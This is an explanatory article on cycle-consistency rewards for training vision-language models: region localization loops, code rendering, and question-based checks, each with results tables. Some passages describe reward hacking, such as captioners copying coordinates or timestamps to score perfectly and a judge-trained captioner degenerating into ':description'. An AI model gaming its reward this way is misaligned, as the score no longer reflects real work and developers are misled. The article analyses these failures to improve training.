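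## Can the return trip be checked exactly, by finding a region again or running code?

When a round trip is scored by redrawing the image, the image generator's randomness and errors affect the score. Two kinds of loop don't need an image generator. In the first, a model describes a marked region of an image, and a localizer uses the description to find the region again. How close it came to the original region can be measured with simple geometry. In the second, a model writes code to reproduce a chart, a web page or an icon, and a renderer runs the code, producing the same picture every time for the same code.

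### Overlap as a score

The usual measure of how well two regions match is intersection over union (IoU). It divides the area that the regions share by the area that they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(R,\hat{R}) = \frac{|R \cap \hat{R}|}{|R \cup \hat{R}|}.$$

Here $R$ is the original region and $\hat{R}$ is the recovered one. Identical regions score 1, and regions that don't overlap score 0. Suppose the original region is a box 100 pixels wide and 100 high, and the localizer returns a box of the same size 20 pixels too far left. The boxes share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the score is 0.67.

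This loop takes less compute than one that generates an image, and it needs less information from the text. An image generator has only the caption to work from, but a localizer also has the photograph, so the description only has to distinguish the region from the rest of the image. If the beach photograph contains one dog, "the dog" is enough, and adding its colour can't raise the score much, but with two dogs the description has to specify which one. In the information bound, the uncertainty is now about which region of a known image was described, which is only 2 bits if there are four equally likely regions.

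The loop therefore rewards details that distinguish a region from others. It does little to reward other true details, and a false detail lowers the score only if it causes the localizer to mislocate the region or return none.

### Early region loops

Researchers used localizers to check descriptions long before they trained large vision-language models this way. Wang, Deng and Jia (2024) note in *Cycle-Consistency Learning for Captioning and Grounding* that Mao and colleagues used one in 2016 to make descriptions of objects less ambiguous. The 2024 paper's system, CyCo, turns the BLIP network into a region captioner and a localizer that share an image encoder, and trains the two together.

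CyCo runs two loops. One starts from a box, writes a description of it and uses the description to find a box again, so it needs no human-written text. The other starts from a phrase, finds a box and describes it, so it needs no human-drawn boxes. Examples that combine an image, a phrase and a box are laborious to collect, but CyCo can learn from a small number of them and many more images that have only boxes or only phrases. Wang and colleagues report that CyCo trained this way came close to fully supervised localizers, and that the loops also helped when every training image had complete labels.

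Only the loop that starts from a box can be checked geometrically. Checking the other loop means comparing two phrases, which is harder because different words can describe the same thing. The paper's illustration describes one person as "right pink and blue person" and as "a woman in a pink snowsuit", which share only the word "pink".

### How CycleGRPO trains one model in both roles

*Actor as Its Own Critic* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the region loop to current vision-language models with a method called CycleGRPO. A single model writes the descriptions and finds the regions. For each marked region, it samples several descriptions and makes several separate attempts to locate the region from each one. With six descriptions and six attempts each, one image requires 36 localizations.

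Let $s_{i,k}$ be the overlap score of attempt $k$ with description $i$. The reward for the description is the average over its $K$ attempts:

$$R_i^{cap} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_{i,k}.$$

Averaging over attempts matters because a vague description can lead to the right region by luck. Suppose the beach photograph also shows a second brown dog beside the rope, and the marked region is the dog under the umbrella. The table gives invented scores for four attempts to find the region from each of four descriptions. A successful attempt scores 0.8.

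| Description | Scores of the four attempts | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A brown dog" | 0.8, 0, 0.8, 0 | 0.40 | −0.26 |
| "A brown dog under a yellow umbrella" | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| "A brown dog beside a rope" | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.00 | −1.31 |
| "A brown dog under a yellow umbrella, waiting for its owner" | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

Training makes the model more likely to mention the umbrella and less likely to write only "a brown dog", even though that description is true. The last description scores the same as the second because the example assumes the localizer ignores the clause about the owner.

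The localization attempts earn rewards too, since the training data contain the correct region. Zhang and colleagues multiply each attempt's overlap by the reward of the description it came from, so that poor descriptions have less influence on the localizer. *Generalized CycleGRPO for Fine-Grained Multimodal Understanding and Grounding*, a later version from an overlapping team, drops this factor and compares each attempt only with the other attempts for the same description. The factor would cancel there anyway, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards being compared.

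Vague descriptions can therefore still teach the localizer a preference that has no basis in the text. In the example, "a brown dog" fits both dogs equally well, but the two attempts that found the right dog get an advantage of 0.87 and the two that found the other dog get −0.87. If the marked dog is usually the larger one, the localizer will learn to pick the larger dog whenever the text doesn't specify. The model would then recover regions from descriptions that a person would find ambiguous.

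The two roles share their weights, and the later version adds the gradients from both roles before each update. The image encoder stays frozen, as in CycleCap.

For masks, which mark the exact pixels of an object, the check only approximates the formula. Zhang and colleagues start from SAMTok, a model that represents any mask as two special tokens. Turning tokens back into pixels thousands of times would slow training, so they compare the tokens instead. An exact match scores 1.0, a match on the first token scores 0.8, and a weaker partial match scores 0.4. A recovered mask could overlap well with the original and still score poorly if its first token differs. For boxes or stretches of video, the training procedure can compute the overlap directly.

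The localizer's instructions also require the model to check that every detail in the description is accurate and to return nothing if no object matches. A description of "a brown dog with a red collar" could then fail if the dog has no collar. But the same model writes and checks the description, so if it mistakes a shadow for a collar when writing, it will probably make the same mistake when searching.

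### Rules against copying the answer

The model receives the region as coordinates, mask tokens or timestamps, so it could earn a perfect score by copying these into the description. For example, the caption "the event from 8 to 11 seconds" identifies the right part of a video without describing anything in it.

*Generalized CycleGRPO* has several rules against copying the answer into the caption. For video intervals, the reward penalises any timestamp in the caption, and the training procedure deletes timestamps before passing the text to the localizer. The deletion removes any benefit from copying, and the penalty discourages it. In the version that tracks objects through a video, the instructions also forbid coordinates, object tags and frame numbers. Further checks discourage repetition and reduce the reward when the localizer returns an invalid number of intervals.

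These rules detect only explicit copying. A phrase like "near the start of the video" contains no timestamp, but it may narrow the search as much as a timestamp would. Banning such phrases would also remove legitimate descriptions. The paper acknowledges that its rules cannot list every implicit shortcut.

### Results on images

Zhang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter SAMTok model on 20,000 images with object masks and no captions, plus 1,000 phrases that describe something absent from the image. On GroundingSuite, which tests how well a model finds what a phrase describes, the later paper reports a rise in average overlap from 57.5% to 68.2%. Phrases that refer to several objects improved most, from 62.0% to 78.3%. (The results for the other categories are hard to interpret, because two tables in the conference paper attach different category names to the same numbers.)

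The gain was much smaller with a larger starting model. An 8-billion-parameter version of SAMTok improved only from 63.1% to 64.5%.

The more useful comparison is with training in one direction at a time. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison on a different dataset, where each region came with a reference caption written by a human or a machine. One model learned only to describe regions, with an AI judge comparing its text to the reference. Another learned only to find regions from the reference captions. The full loop used neither the captions nor the judge. The first two result columns come from DLC-Bench, which scores region descriptions on whether they include correct details and avoid false ones.

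| Training | Correct details included | False details avoided | GroundingSuite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5 | 80.4 | 57.5 |
| Descriptions only | 46.7 | 85.6 | 56.9 |
| Localization only | 43.2 | 80.4 | 65.0 |
| Full loop | 50.6 | 85.4 | 68.5 |

Training in one direction did not improve the other. The loop improved both, and it taught the model to avoid false details about as well as the AI judge did (85.4 against 85.6). This is better evidence about truthfulness than most redrawing experiments provide. On GroundingSuite, however, localization-only training accounts for 7.5 points of the loop's 11-point gain.

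The effect on false details was smaller in other runs. In the later paper's main run, the score for including correct details rose by 8.9 points and the score for avoiding false ones by 2.8. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B with boxes instead of masks, the first score rose from 41.0 to 49.4, while the second fell from 65.4 to 65.0. As with redrawing, the loop helped more with omissions than with false details.

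### Absent targets and position questions

In the GRES benchmark, a phrase may refer to one object, several or none. The share of phrases with no matching object that the model correctly rejected rose from 58.7% to 92.5%. Zhang and colleagues, whose own run reached 92.1%, attribute the improvement to the loop's penalty on descriptions that do not lead back to their region.

A simpler explanation is that the model learned to reject absent targets mainly from the 1,000 phrases with no target. Every region in the loop exists, so the loop gives the model little practice with phrases that match nothing. The conference paper also tested ordinary GRPO, which trained the model to find regions from its own descriptions but did not reward the descriptions. That version rejected 97.9% of absent targets, more than the loop version did.

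Ordinary GRPO may have made the model too quick to reject targets. Its average overlap on GRES was 70.8%, slightly below the starting model's 71.2%, while the model trained with the loop reached 78.2%. The loop seems to have helped the model find targets that were present without losing much of its ability to reject absent ones.

The loop also lowered accuracy on position questions from 76.6% to 73.4% on GAR-Bench-VQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about marked regions. Zhang and colleagues explain that training favours attributes such as colour and shape because recovering a mask depends more on them than on spatial relations. The explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for the effect is weak. The percentages fit a test with 64 position questions, in which case the model gave two fewer correct answers. Similarly, the overall rise from 64.2% to 64.9% amounts to three more correct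 answers out of 424.

Sampling more descriptions per image and more localizations per description improved results on GroundingSuite, but the number of localizations grew steeply. Two of each gave 62.5% with 4 localizations per image, six of each gave 67.6% with 36, and ten of each gave 69.2% with 100.

### From images to video

Most of the method carries over to video. The region becomes the stretch of time an event occupies, and overlap is the time two stretches share divided by the total time they cover together. In one of the later paper's examples, an event lasts from 8 to 10.9 seconds. The starting model answered 5 to 12 seconds, an overlap of 0.41, and the trained model answered 8 to 10 seconds, an overlap of 0.69.

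To follow an object through a video, *Generalized CycleGRPO* uses a list of boxes, each with a time. It pairs each recovered box with at most one original box, counts no overlap if their times differ by more than three seconds, and adds up the shared area $I$. The score is

$$S = \frac{I}{\sum_a |B_a| + \sum_b |\hat{B}_b| - I},$$

where $B_a$ are the original boxes and $\hat{B}_b$ the recovered ones. A model can't raise this score by listing many boxes in the hope that some will match, because every extra box makes the denominator larger. The right object at the wrong time earns nothing.

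Vague descriptions are also a bigger problem in video. If a cook stirs a pan three times, "the cook stirs the pan" fits all three moments, so it can't identify any one of them. The description has to include what happened just before, what changed or how the action ended.

### What DOVE measures

The team built a benchmark called DOVE to test whether captions include such details. It has 180 videos, each showing the same kind of event two to five times, and 530 target moments in all. Gemini 3 Pro proposed annotations, and people checked and corrected them. The model under test describes one moment. A language model that never sees the video then reads the description alongside multiple-choice questions about the order of events, changes in people or objects, and outcomes. For each of the 1,223 questions, it decides whether the description supports the right answer, supports a wrong one or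 is inconclusive.

The main score, Temporal Evidence Coverage, is the share of questions for which the description supports the right answer, averaged over the three types. Most models do badly because their descriptions omit these details. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 17.3%, and 71% of the questions concerned something missing from its descriptions.

Generalized CycleGRPO raised the score of Qwen3-VL-4B from 14.8% to 33.3%. The 95% confidence interval for the gain, estimated by resampling the videos, is 15.8 to 21.3 points. The ablation shows how much of the gain came from completing the round trip. All the trained models in this table used the same videos. The third column is 100 minus the published percentages of questions with a supported right answer and questions that the description didn't settle.

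| Training | Evidence coverage | Wrong answer supported | Overlap on Charades |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.8 | 10.2 | 45.6 |
| Descriptions only | 17.0 | 8.1 | 49.0 |
| Localization only | 29.4 | 17.8 | 51.2 |
| Full loop | 33.3 | 15.9 | 51.9 |

Localization-only training already reached 29.4%, so the closed loop added 3.9 points of the 18.5-point gain. On Charades, a test of finding events in videos, it added 0.7 points of the 6.3-point gain. These differences understate the loop's practical advantage, because both one-way methods needed outside captions during reinforcement learning and the loop didn't.

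Learning to find events improved the video model's descriptions surprisingly much, whereas localization-only training on images had left description scores unchanged. The difference may come from an earlier supervised stage. Before reinforcement learning, the team trained the video model on paired examples in both directions, using half of the source videos. The table's first row is the original Qwen3-VL, without this stage, so some of the gain could come from the supervised training. However, the descriptions-only model started from the same supervised version and reached only 17.0%.

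After the full training, descriptions supported a wrong answer to 15.9% of the questions, up from 10.2% (third column). The model wrote more that the judge could check, and some of it was false. When its descriptions settled a question, the answer was right 68% of the time, up from 59%. But the descriptions-only model also reached 68%, and it supported fewer wrong answers than the model did before training. Evidence coverage doesn't show how many wrong answers the descriptions supported, because it scores wrong answers and omissions both as zero.

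The gains also varied with the test and the starting model. On QVHighlights, another test of finding moments in videos, Qwen3-VL's average overlap rose only from 61.7% to 61.8%, while a model that already specialised in finding events improved from 62.2% to 64.5%. The loop helped most clearly in the experiments that combined time and position. On TVGBench, descriptions-only training raised the score from 21.1% to 23.7%, localization-only training raised it to 24.9%, and the full loop raised it to 28.5%.

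The paper describes two limits of its method. A description can lead back to its region even if it is incomplete, is awkwardly worded or includes unsupported details. The loop also needs a starting model that can already localize reasonably well, because a poor localizer gives the descriptions unreliable rewards.

### What a renderer makes exact

A localizer is still a neural network, so it can misinterpret a description or guess the right region from a bad one. A renderer is an ordinary program with fixed rules, so code that draws a red circle produces a red circle every time. Because the rules are fixed, training can't produce a private meaning for "red" that the model and the renderer share.

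A renderer produces one definite picture, and researchers can choose a similarity score based on squared pixel error. This comes close to the simple case in which the score ranks outputs in the same order as the log-probability in the information bound.

The method works only for pictures that a practical program can reproduce, such as charts, web pages, icons and diagrams, so it can't be used on the beach photograph.

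### Vector graphics

In *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to turn images into SVG code, which describes a picture through shapes, lines and colours. Earlier models had learned to imitate example files one token at a time, and their training never compared the resulting picture with the original. On complicated images, their output often became incoherent and repetitive.

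The model first learns to imitate the SVG code in 1.7 million pairs of images and SVG files. It then writes 64 versions of the code for each new image, a renderer draws them all, and GRPO trains the model towards the versions with the highest rewards. Rodriguez and colleagues subtract the group's average reward but don't divide by the standard deviation. A group of drawings with nearly equal rewards therefore produces only small updates, which avoids one weakness of CycleCap's formula.

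The pixel reward is

$$R_{img} = \mathrm{clip}\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\lVert \tilde{x} - \tilde{x}' \rVert^2,\ -1,\ 1\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of pixels, $\tilde{x}$ is the original image and $\tilde{x}'$ the drawing, both rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The clip keeps the reward between −1 and 1. A second reward compares only the edges in the two images, a third uses DreamSim, and a fourth discourages long code:

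$$R_{len} = 1 - \left(\frac{\max(0,\ L - L_0/2)}{L_0}\right)^2.$$

Here $L$ is the length of the model's code and $L_0$ is the length of the example file. Code as long as the example scores 0.75, and only code at most half as long scores the full 1. Because this term needs an example file for every image, the second stage still depends partly on reference code, even though it doesn't require the model to match the example's contents.

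Imitation reduced the pixel error of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 23.10 to 8.60, and rendering feedback then reduced it to 4.01. Rendering feedback also shortened the code, from an average of about 2,800 tokens longer than the example files to about 250 tokens longer. Without the imitation stage, the error fell only to 14.23. The untrained model wrote SVG so poorly that little in its attempts was worth reinforcing.

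Many different programs can draw the same picture. The length reward deals with this problem, which an exact renderer can't solve. A person might draw an apple as one rounded shape with a gradient, while a tracing tool could cover the same area with hundreds of small patches. One such tool, LIVE, achieved a pixel error of 2.22, lower than that of any of the trained models, but its files were about 18,000 tokens longer than the examples. These files reproduce the picture closely, but they don't show how it is organised and are hard to edit.

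### Charts and web pages

*Learning Only with Images* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to charts and web pages with a method called RRVF. The model writes Python code for a chart or HTML for a page, a program runs it, and a larger vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, compares the result with the original. During training, the larger model also describes the differences in words, as GPT-4o does in RICO, and the smaller model can revise its code over up to four turns. In the tests, the smaller model gets one attempt and no feedback.

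The method relies on comparing two charts being easier than writing the code to draw one. The trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 64.36 on ChartMimic, a test of reproducing charts, while its much larger judge scored 47.30 when it wrote the code itself.

The reward combines three terms, with weights of 0.2 for visual similarity, 0.8 for correct format and working code, and 1.0 for using the rendering tool. Chen and colleagues call similarity the primary term, although it has the smallest weight. But when all the attempts for an image earn the same format and tool-use rewards, those two terms drop out of the advantages, and the attempts differ only in similarity.

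The main comparison is with supervised training on the correct code for the same kind of charts.

| Training | Code that runs | Text | Layout | Chart type | Colour | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.83 | 30.01 | 55.79 | 36.50 | 26.91 | 38.17 |
| Supervised, with code | 69.00 | 56.97 | 63.60 | 60.53 | 51.89 | 60.17 |
| RRVF, images only | 97.83 | 62.47 | 80.97 | 53.56 | 46.41 | 64.36 |

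RRVF did better overall than supervised training without seeing any of the correct code, but did worse on chart type and colour. Its largest lead was in writing code that runs, which a renderer can check with certainty.

That lead probably explains RRVF's higher overall score. On Plot2Code, another chart benchmark, the published figures show that code that fails to run scores zero. If ChartMimic does the same, the charts that did run had an average overall score of about 66 for RRVF and 87 for supervised training. This comparison is somewhat unfair to RRVF because a model whose code often fails may succeed mainly on easy charts, as Chen and colleagues point out about Plot2Code. Even so, the figures suggest that RRVF taught the model to produce working charts more reliably than accurate ones.

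RRVF had a clear advantage on new kinds of charts. When the researchers tested both models on Plot2Code without further training, the share of code that ran fell from 69% to 49% for the supervised model and only from 98% to 96% for RRVF. Imitation seems to have tied the supervised model to the coding patterns of its training set, whereas RRVF's training accepts any code that draws the right picture.

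### What the similarity metric still has to decide

An exact renderer removes the return model's errors, but the reward still depends on how the training procedure compares the two pictures. A wrong digit on an axis might change 150 pixels in an 800-by-600 chart, about 0.03% of the picture, yet it could make a profit of 3 million appear to be 8 million. Shifting the entire chart by a few pixels would change far more pixels without making any of its information false.

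Rodriguez and colleagues' pixel reward has a similar limitation. It rescales images to remove differences in overall brightness and contrast, so that the reward focuses on structure. If the model's code drew the whole picture at half the contrast, this term would still give it a perfect score. DreamSim might detect the difference, which is one reason to combine several metrics. In Rodriguez and colleagues' tests, pixel rewards alone produced precise drawings that matched the originals less well in content, and the best results came from combining pixel and semantic rewards with the length penalty.

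Squared error can also reward a statement that is never true. In the earlier collection, 90% of the cups are red and 10% are blue. A model that can't see colour would still have to choose one, because code can't easily leave the colour open. With red written as (1, 0, 0) and blue as (0, 0, 1), always choosing red gives an average squared error of 0.20. Always choosing a reddish purple, (0.9, 0, 0.1), gives a lower error of 0.18, so training on this score would teach the model to draw every cup in a colour that none of them has.

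An AI judge such as the one in RRVF can weigh differences by their importance and might treat the wrong digit as serious. But it can also miss the digit, so the reward's accuracy is limited by how well the judge detects differences.

Some of what a model writes in chart code has no effect on the picture. The code can contain a comment that gives the source of the data, or a variable named "sales_2019" when nothing in the image mentions sales or a year. Neither affects the score under any metric that compares only the pictures.

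## Can a round trip check the answer to a question about an image?

A caption or a piece of chart code has enough detail to rebuild at least part of a picture, but the answer to a question usually doesn't. Suppose a model answers "two" when asked how many cups are on the table in a photograph of a kitchen. No generator could redraw the kitchen from that word. An answer that can be any digit from 0 to 9 carries at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits, a tiny fraction of the information in the photograph.

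Round trips for question answering therefore keep the image available on the way back, as the region loops do, and a return model can try to recover only the question from the image and the answer. But an answer of "two" may also fit the number of chairs or windows in the kitchen, so the recovered question can differ from the original even when the answer was right. For this reason, researchers usually add a step in which the model answers the recovered question and the training procedure compares the two answers. A different approach is to have the model describe the image and test whether a reader who sees only the description can answer questions about the image.

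### An early loop through the question

Models at the time often changed their answer when someone reworded the question. Shah, Chen and colleagues (2019) used the loop to correct this problem in *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering*. To measure it, they collected three human rewordings of each of 40,504 questions and counted how often a model got all four versions right. Pythia, one of the best models of 2018, did so for only 39.5% of the questions.

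Each training example has an image $I$, a question $Q$ and a correct answer $A$. The answering model $F$ predicts $A' = F(Q, I)$. A question generator then writes $Q' = G(A', I)$, and $F$ answers the new question, giving $A'' = F(Q', I)$. The loss is

$$\ell_{\text{answer}}(A', A) + \ell_{\text{question}}(Q', Q) + 0.5\,\ell_{\text{loop}}(A'', A).$$

The first term trains ordinary question answering, the second trains the generator to reproduce the original question, and the third, with half the weight, trains $F$ to answer the generated question correctly. The loop compares $A''$ with the correct answer $A$, not with the model's own answer $A'$, so repeating a mistake does not lower the loss. The method therefore needs labelled data.

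An answer such as "yes" could fit many different questions, so Shah and colleagues also gave the generator the probability of every possible answer and directed it to the image regions that $F$ had used.

Even so, many generated questions did not match the original, and training $F$ to give the same answer to a different question taught it mistakes. Shah and colleagues added a gate that keeps a generated question only if $F$ answers it correctly or it is very similar to the original. They also started the loop only after 5,500 training steps, because bad outputs from two poorly trained networks could still be consistent with each other. The table shows accuracy on a standard test for Pythia and two other models, BUTD and BAN, as the researchers added each part.

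| Training | BUTD | Pythia | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering only | 66.25 | 68.43 | 69.64 |
| Also recovering the question | 66.83 | 68.58 | 69.69 |
| Also answering every generated question | 62.18 | 63.77 | 66.31 |
| With the gate | 67.55 | 68.88 | 69.87 |

Without the gate, the full loop lowered the models' scores by 3.3 to 4.7 points. With the gate, the loop raised them by 0.2 to 1.3 points. The benefit was larger for reworded questions. Pythia answered all four versions correctly for 44.3% of the questions, up from 39.5%, and BUTD improved from 34.5% to 42.6%.

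### How R-C2 checks an answer

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind CycleGRPO, built a loop in *R-C2* for current vision-language models that doesn't need labelled question-answer pairs. They noticed that a model may answer a question differently when given a screenshot of a web page than when given the page's HTML. In their example, the question is which body spray under $15 has 12 reviews. The model names the right product from one version of the page and a competing product from the other.

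Each training example has an image view and a text view of the same content. For a web page, the text view is the HTML. For datasets that have only images, the model in training writes the text view itself. The loop then has four steps:

1. The model proposes a candidate answer from one of the views.
2. It writes a question that the candidate would answer, once from the text view and once from the image view.
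3. It answers each of these two questions from each view, which gives four answers.
4. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the candidate and 0 if it doesn't, and GRPO trains the model on these rewards.

To save compute, Zhang and colleagues generate all the questions before training, so GRPO trains only the answering step. In effect, the model's candidate answer becomes the label for a question the model wrote.

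A question can make this test too easy. A model can answer "What colour is the red cup?" with "red" without looking at the image. The instructions in the *R-C2* supplement are meant to prevent this. For charts, they rule out yes-or-no questions and questions that reveal the answer, and for documents they require a question with only one possible answer. But the method has no gate like Shah and colleagues' to remove questions that break these rules.

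One of the published examples shows why a gate might help. The image compares the particle masses and speeds in two samples, A and B, and the candidate answer is "B". From the image, the model generates a question about which sample had a higher concentration of compound X after 24 hours of incubation, although the example includes neither a compound nor an incubation. Training on this question would reward the model for answering "B" when the image gives no basis for an answer.

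### R-C2 and majority voting

To train a model without labels, developers often use majority voting. The model answers a question several times, and its most common answer becomes the label. Zhang and colleagues object that if the model makes the same mistake in most attempts, the mistake becomes the label and training reinforces it. Pooling attempts from the two views doesn't necessarily help. In one of their examples, all three attempts from one view are right and all three from the other give the same wrong answer, so the vote is tied.

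R-C2 has an advantage over voting here because it discards the original question. With voting, if the model miscounts the cups as two, "two" becomes the label for the question about cups. In R-C2, the model writes a new question that "two" would answer. That question might be about the two chairs in the image, and the reward would then reinforce a correct answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on seven datasets covering charts, documents, infographics, science and maths problems, everyday photographs and shopping pages. The table gives average accuracy when the models received the content as text or as an image.

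| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, text | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, image | Qwen3-VL-8B, text | Qwen3-VL-8B, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5 | 76.7 | 72.7 | 84.6 |
| Voting across both views | 68.8 | 77.7 | 74.3 | 85.3 |
| R-C2 | 70.3 | 79.5 | 74.9 | 85.7 |

R-C2 beat voting by 1.5 to 1.8 points with the smaller model and by about half a point with the larger one. The largest gains over the untrained model were on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, where the smaller model improved from 76.0% to 83.3% with images. On scanned documents, voting did slightly better than R-C2 with images.

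These averages overstate what R-C2 achieved without labels. For at least two of the datasets, the figures come from runs in which Zhang and colleagues started the loop from the correct answers in the training set. They also report results for runs in which the model proposed its own candidates. The next table shows the smaller model's accuracy, averaged over text and images.

| Training | Everyday photographs (A-OKVQA) | Shopping pages (VWA) |
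|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 | 66.0 |
| Voting across both views | 81.0 | 68.9 |
| R-C2, model's own answers | 79.5 | 70.1 |
| R-C2, answers from the training set | 82.0 | 70.8 |

Using its own answers, the model did worse than voting did on photographs but better on shopping pages. This fits the idea that the loop works best when the second view is independent of the first, though two datasets aren't enough to confirm it. A web page's HTML contains the prices and product names directly, while the text view of a photograph is only somebody's description of it.

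Switching between views also accounts for less of the gain than Zhang and colleagues' argument suggests. On ScienceQA, a version that wrote and answered each question from the same view raised image accuracy from 76.0% to 81.7%, and adding the paths that switch views raised it to 83.3%. Conflicts between the views were still useful training examples. Increasing their share of a fixed-size training set from zero to half raised image accuracy from 77.5% to 81.1%. This is partly because GRPO learns from differences within a group of answers, and there are none when every answer matches the candidate.

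### Asking questions of a description

*CapRL* uses questions to grade a caption. The captioner describes an image without seeing the questions. A language model that can't see the image then answers multiple-choice questions about it, using only the caption. The reward for caption $c$ is the share of correct answers:

$$R(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[M(c, q_k) = a_k\big].$$

$M$ is the text-only reader, $q_k$ is a question drawn from those written for the image, $a_k$ is its stored answer, and the bracket is 1 when the reader's answer matches the stored one. Training shuffles the answer options each time because language models tend to favour certain positions in a list. In the terms used for redrawing, the reader is a frozen return model that recovers selected facts instead of the whole picture.

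A larger vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, wrote the questions and answers. The researchers kept a question only if the small Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered it correctly with the image and incorrectly without it. About 75,000 images remained. *CapRL++* uses newer models to write the questions and extends the method to video. Some of the video questions ask when an event happens, and there is an extra reward for timestamps in the right order.

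A question can test a detail that barely affects an image metric, such as a digit on the axis of a profit chart. If the caption gets the digit wrong, a reader who relies on the caption will give the wrong profit figure. CapRL's largest gains were indeed on charts and infographics. When a text-only reader answered from the captions, accuracy rose from 40.2% to 64.8% on InfoVQA, a test of infographics, and from 46.4% to 55.0% on MMStar, a general test. Across all the tests, the trained 3-billion-parameter captioner averaged 48.3%, the same as the 72-billion-parameter model.

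That comparison favours CapRL because the test works the same way as the training reward and uses a reader from the same family. Training new vision-language models on the captions was a more independent test. When the models were trained on the same images from an existing dataset, ShareGPT4V, and only the captions differed, those trained on CapRL's captions averaged 58.7%, compared with 56.7% for those trained on the original captions. This suggests that CapRL's captions are more useful, but the main experiments did not include a hallucination benchmark.

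The questions were also harder to exploit than an AI judge's scores. One judge scored short captions higher, and the captioner trained on its scores eventually wrote only ":description". Another scored long captions higher, and the captioner wrote passages unrelated to the image.

In a smaller experiment, one question per image worked almost as well as three, raising the average score on five tests from 40.6% to 48.0%, compared with 48.5% for three. One question is probably almost enough because the captioner can't predict which detail it will be about, so the captioner gets a higher reward by describing everything it can.

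The same reasoning doesn't apply to ungrounded statements. Suppose the only question about the photograph of the dog on the beach is "What colour is the umbrella?" A caption that puts the dog under a yellow umbrella earns full reward, even if it adds that the dog is near the water on the first day of summer. A question about what lies next to the dog might expose the claim about the water. Over many images, the reward can therefore discourage mistakes about things that question writers often choose, such as colours, counts and positions. It has little effect on claims about the season or the dog's mood, which rarely make good multiple-choice questions. And when the captioner can't see a detail that a question might cover, guessing may again earn more than leaving it out.

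The length reward in CapRL++ is meant to stop captioners from padding their text to cover more possible questions. But a caption gets the full length reward up to 2,048 tokens, over five times the length of the captions CycleCap's 7B model wrote, so it can include many unsupported claims without losing any of that reward.

Vision-SR1, from *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025), is a similar method, but the vision-language model supplies its own reward. When a model grades its own output, whatever caused a mistake may also cause it to miss that mistake. This is less likely with a separately trained reader.

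### How a miscount survives the loop

All of these loops test whether a model's answers agree, but answers can agree and still be wrong. If the kitchen photograph shows three cups, one half hidden behind a jug, and the model usually counts two, its answers can agree on the wrong number.

In R-C2, the model first describes the photograph to create a text view, "Two cups stand beside a jug." It proposes "two" as a candidate answer. It then writes the question "How many cups are on the table?" from the photograph and "How many cups stand beside the jug?" from the description. It answers each question from both the photograph and the description, and gets "two" every time. All four paths earn full reward, although the answer is wrong.

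If the model never gives any other answer, all the advantages are zero and the mistake remains. If the model sometimes counts correctly, training does more harm, because it makes the correct answer less likely. Suppose one of four attempts gives the correct answer, "three", and the others give "two". The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a sample standard deviation of 0.5, so each "two" gets an advantage of 0.5 and "three" gets −1.5.

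The candidate could also have been "three". In that case the rewards for the same four attempts would be reversed, and so would the sign of every advantage. If the model answers "two" with probability $p$ and "three" otherwise, and writes a question about the cups either way, the average push towards "two" is

$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

times what it would be if "two" were always the label. With $p = 0.75$, that is half. A majority vote over eight attempts would choose "two" about nine times in ten, so voting would reinforce the miscount faster. But R-C2 also reinforces it whenever $p$ is above one half. Zhang and colleagues' objection to voting therefore applies to their own method in a weaker form, except when the model happens to write a question for which "two" is true.

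An independent text view can reverse the result. If the photograph came from a shopping page whose HTML listed three cups, the model would answer "three" whenever it read the HTML. If half the candidate answers came from each view, only 37.5% of them would be "two", and training would favour "three". A vote over the pooled answers would usually favour "three" as well, so the correction comes from the HTML rather than the round trip.

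In CapRL, the stored answers come from a larger model. The filter then runs the same questions through Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which is also the model that CapRL trains as its captioner. If the larger model correctly counts three cups but the smaller one counts two, the filter discards the question. If both count two, the filter keeps the question with the wrong answer, and a caption that correctly mentions three cups loses reward. The filter therefore tends to keep questions about facts the captioner could already recognise, so CapRL probably teaches it to report more of those facts rather than to perceive images more accurately.

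Zou, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as Inductive Bias*, reply to the problem by rewarding agreement only between correct answers. Their method, ConsistRoll, asks the same question about an image and a rotated copy. Each answer earns

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{the answer is correct}] + \lambda\,\mathbb{1}[\text{both answers are correct and agree}].$$

If the model gives the wrong answer "two" for both copies of the kitchen photograph, its reward is zero. If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the probabilities of a correct answer for the original and the rotated copy, the expected reward is $\tfrac{1}{2}(p_0 + p_1) + \lambda p_0 p_1$. This increases when either probability increases, so the model can't maximize its reward by giving the same wrong answer for both copies.

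On a group of maths and logic tests, ordinary GRPO raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score from 50.3% to 50.6%, and ConsistRoll raised it to 52.8%. The difference was smaller for the 3B model, at 43.1% and 43.5%. But ConsistRoll, like Shah and colleagues' loop, needs the correct answer to every question.

### Rewarding only the correct answer

If a dataset includes correct answers, developers can skip the round trip and reward the model for matching those answers. This often improves benchmark scores, but it may not train the model to use the image.

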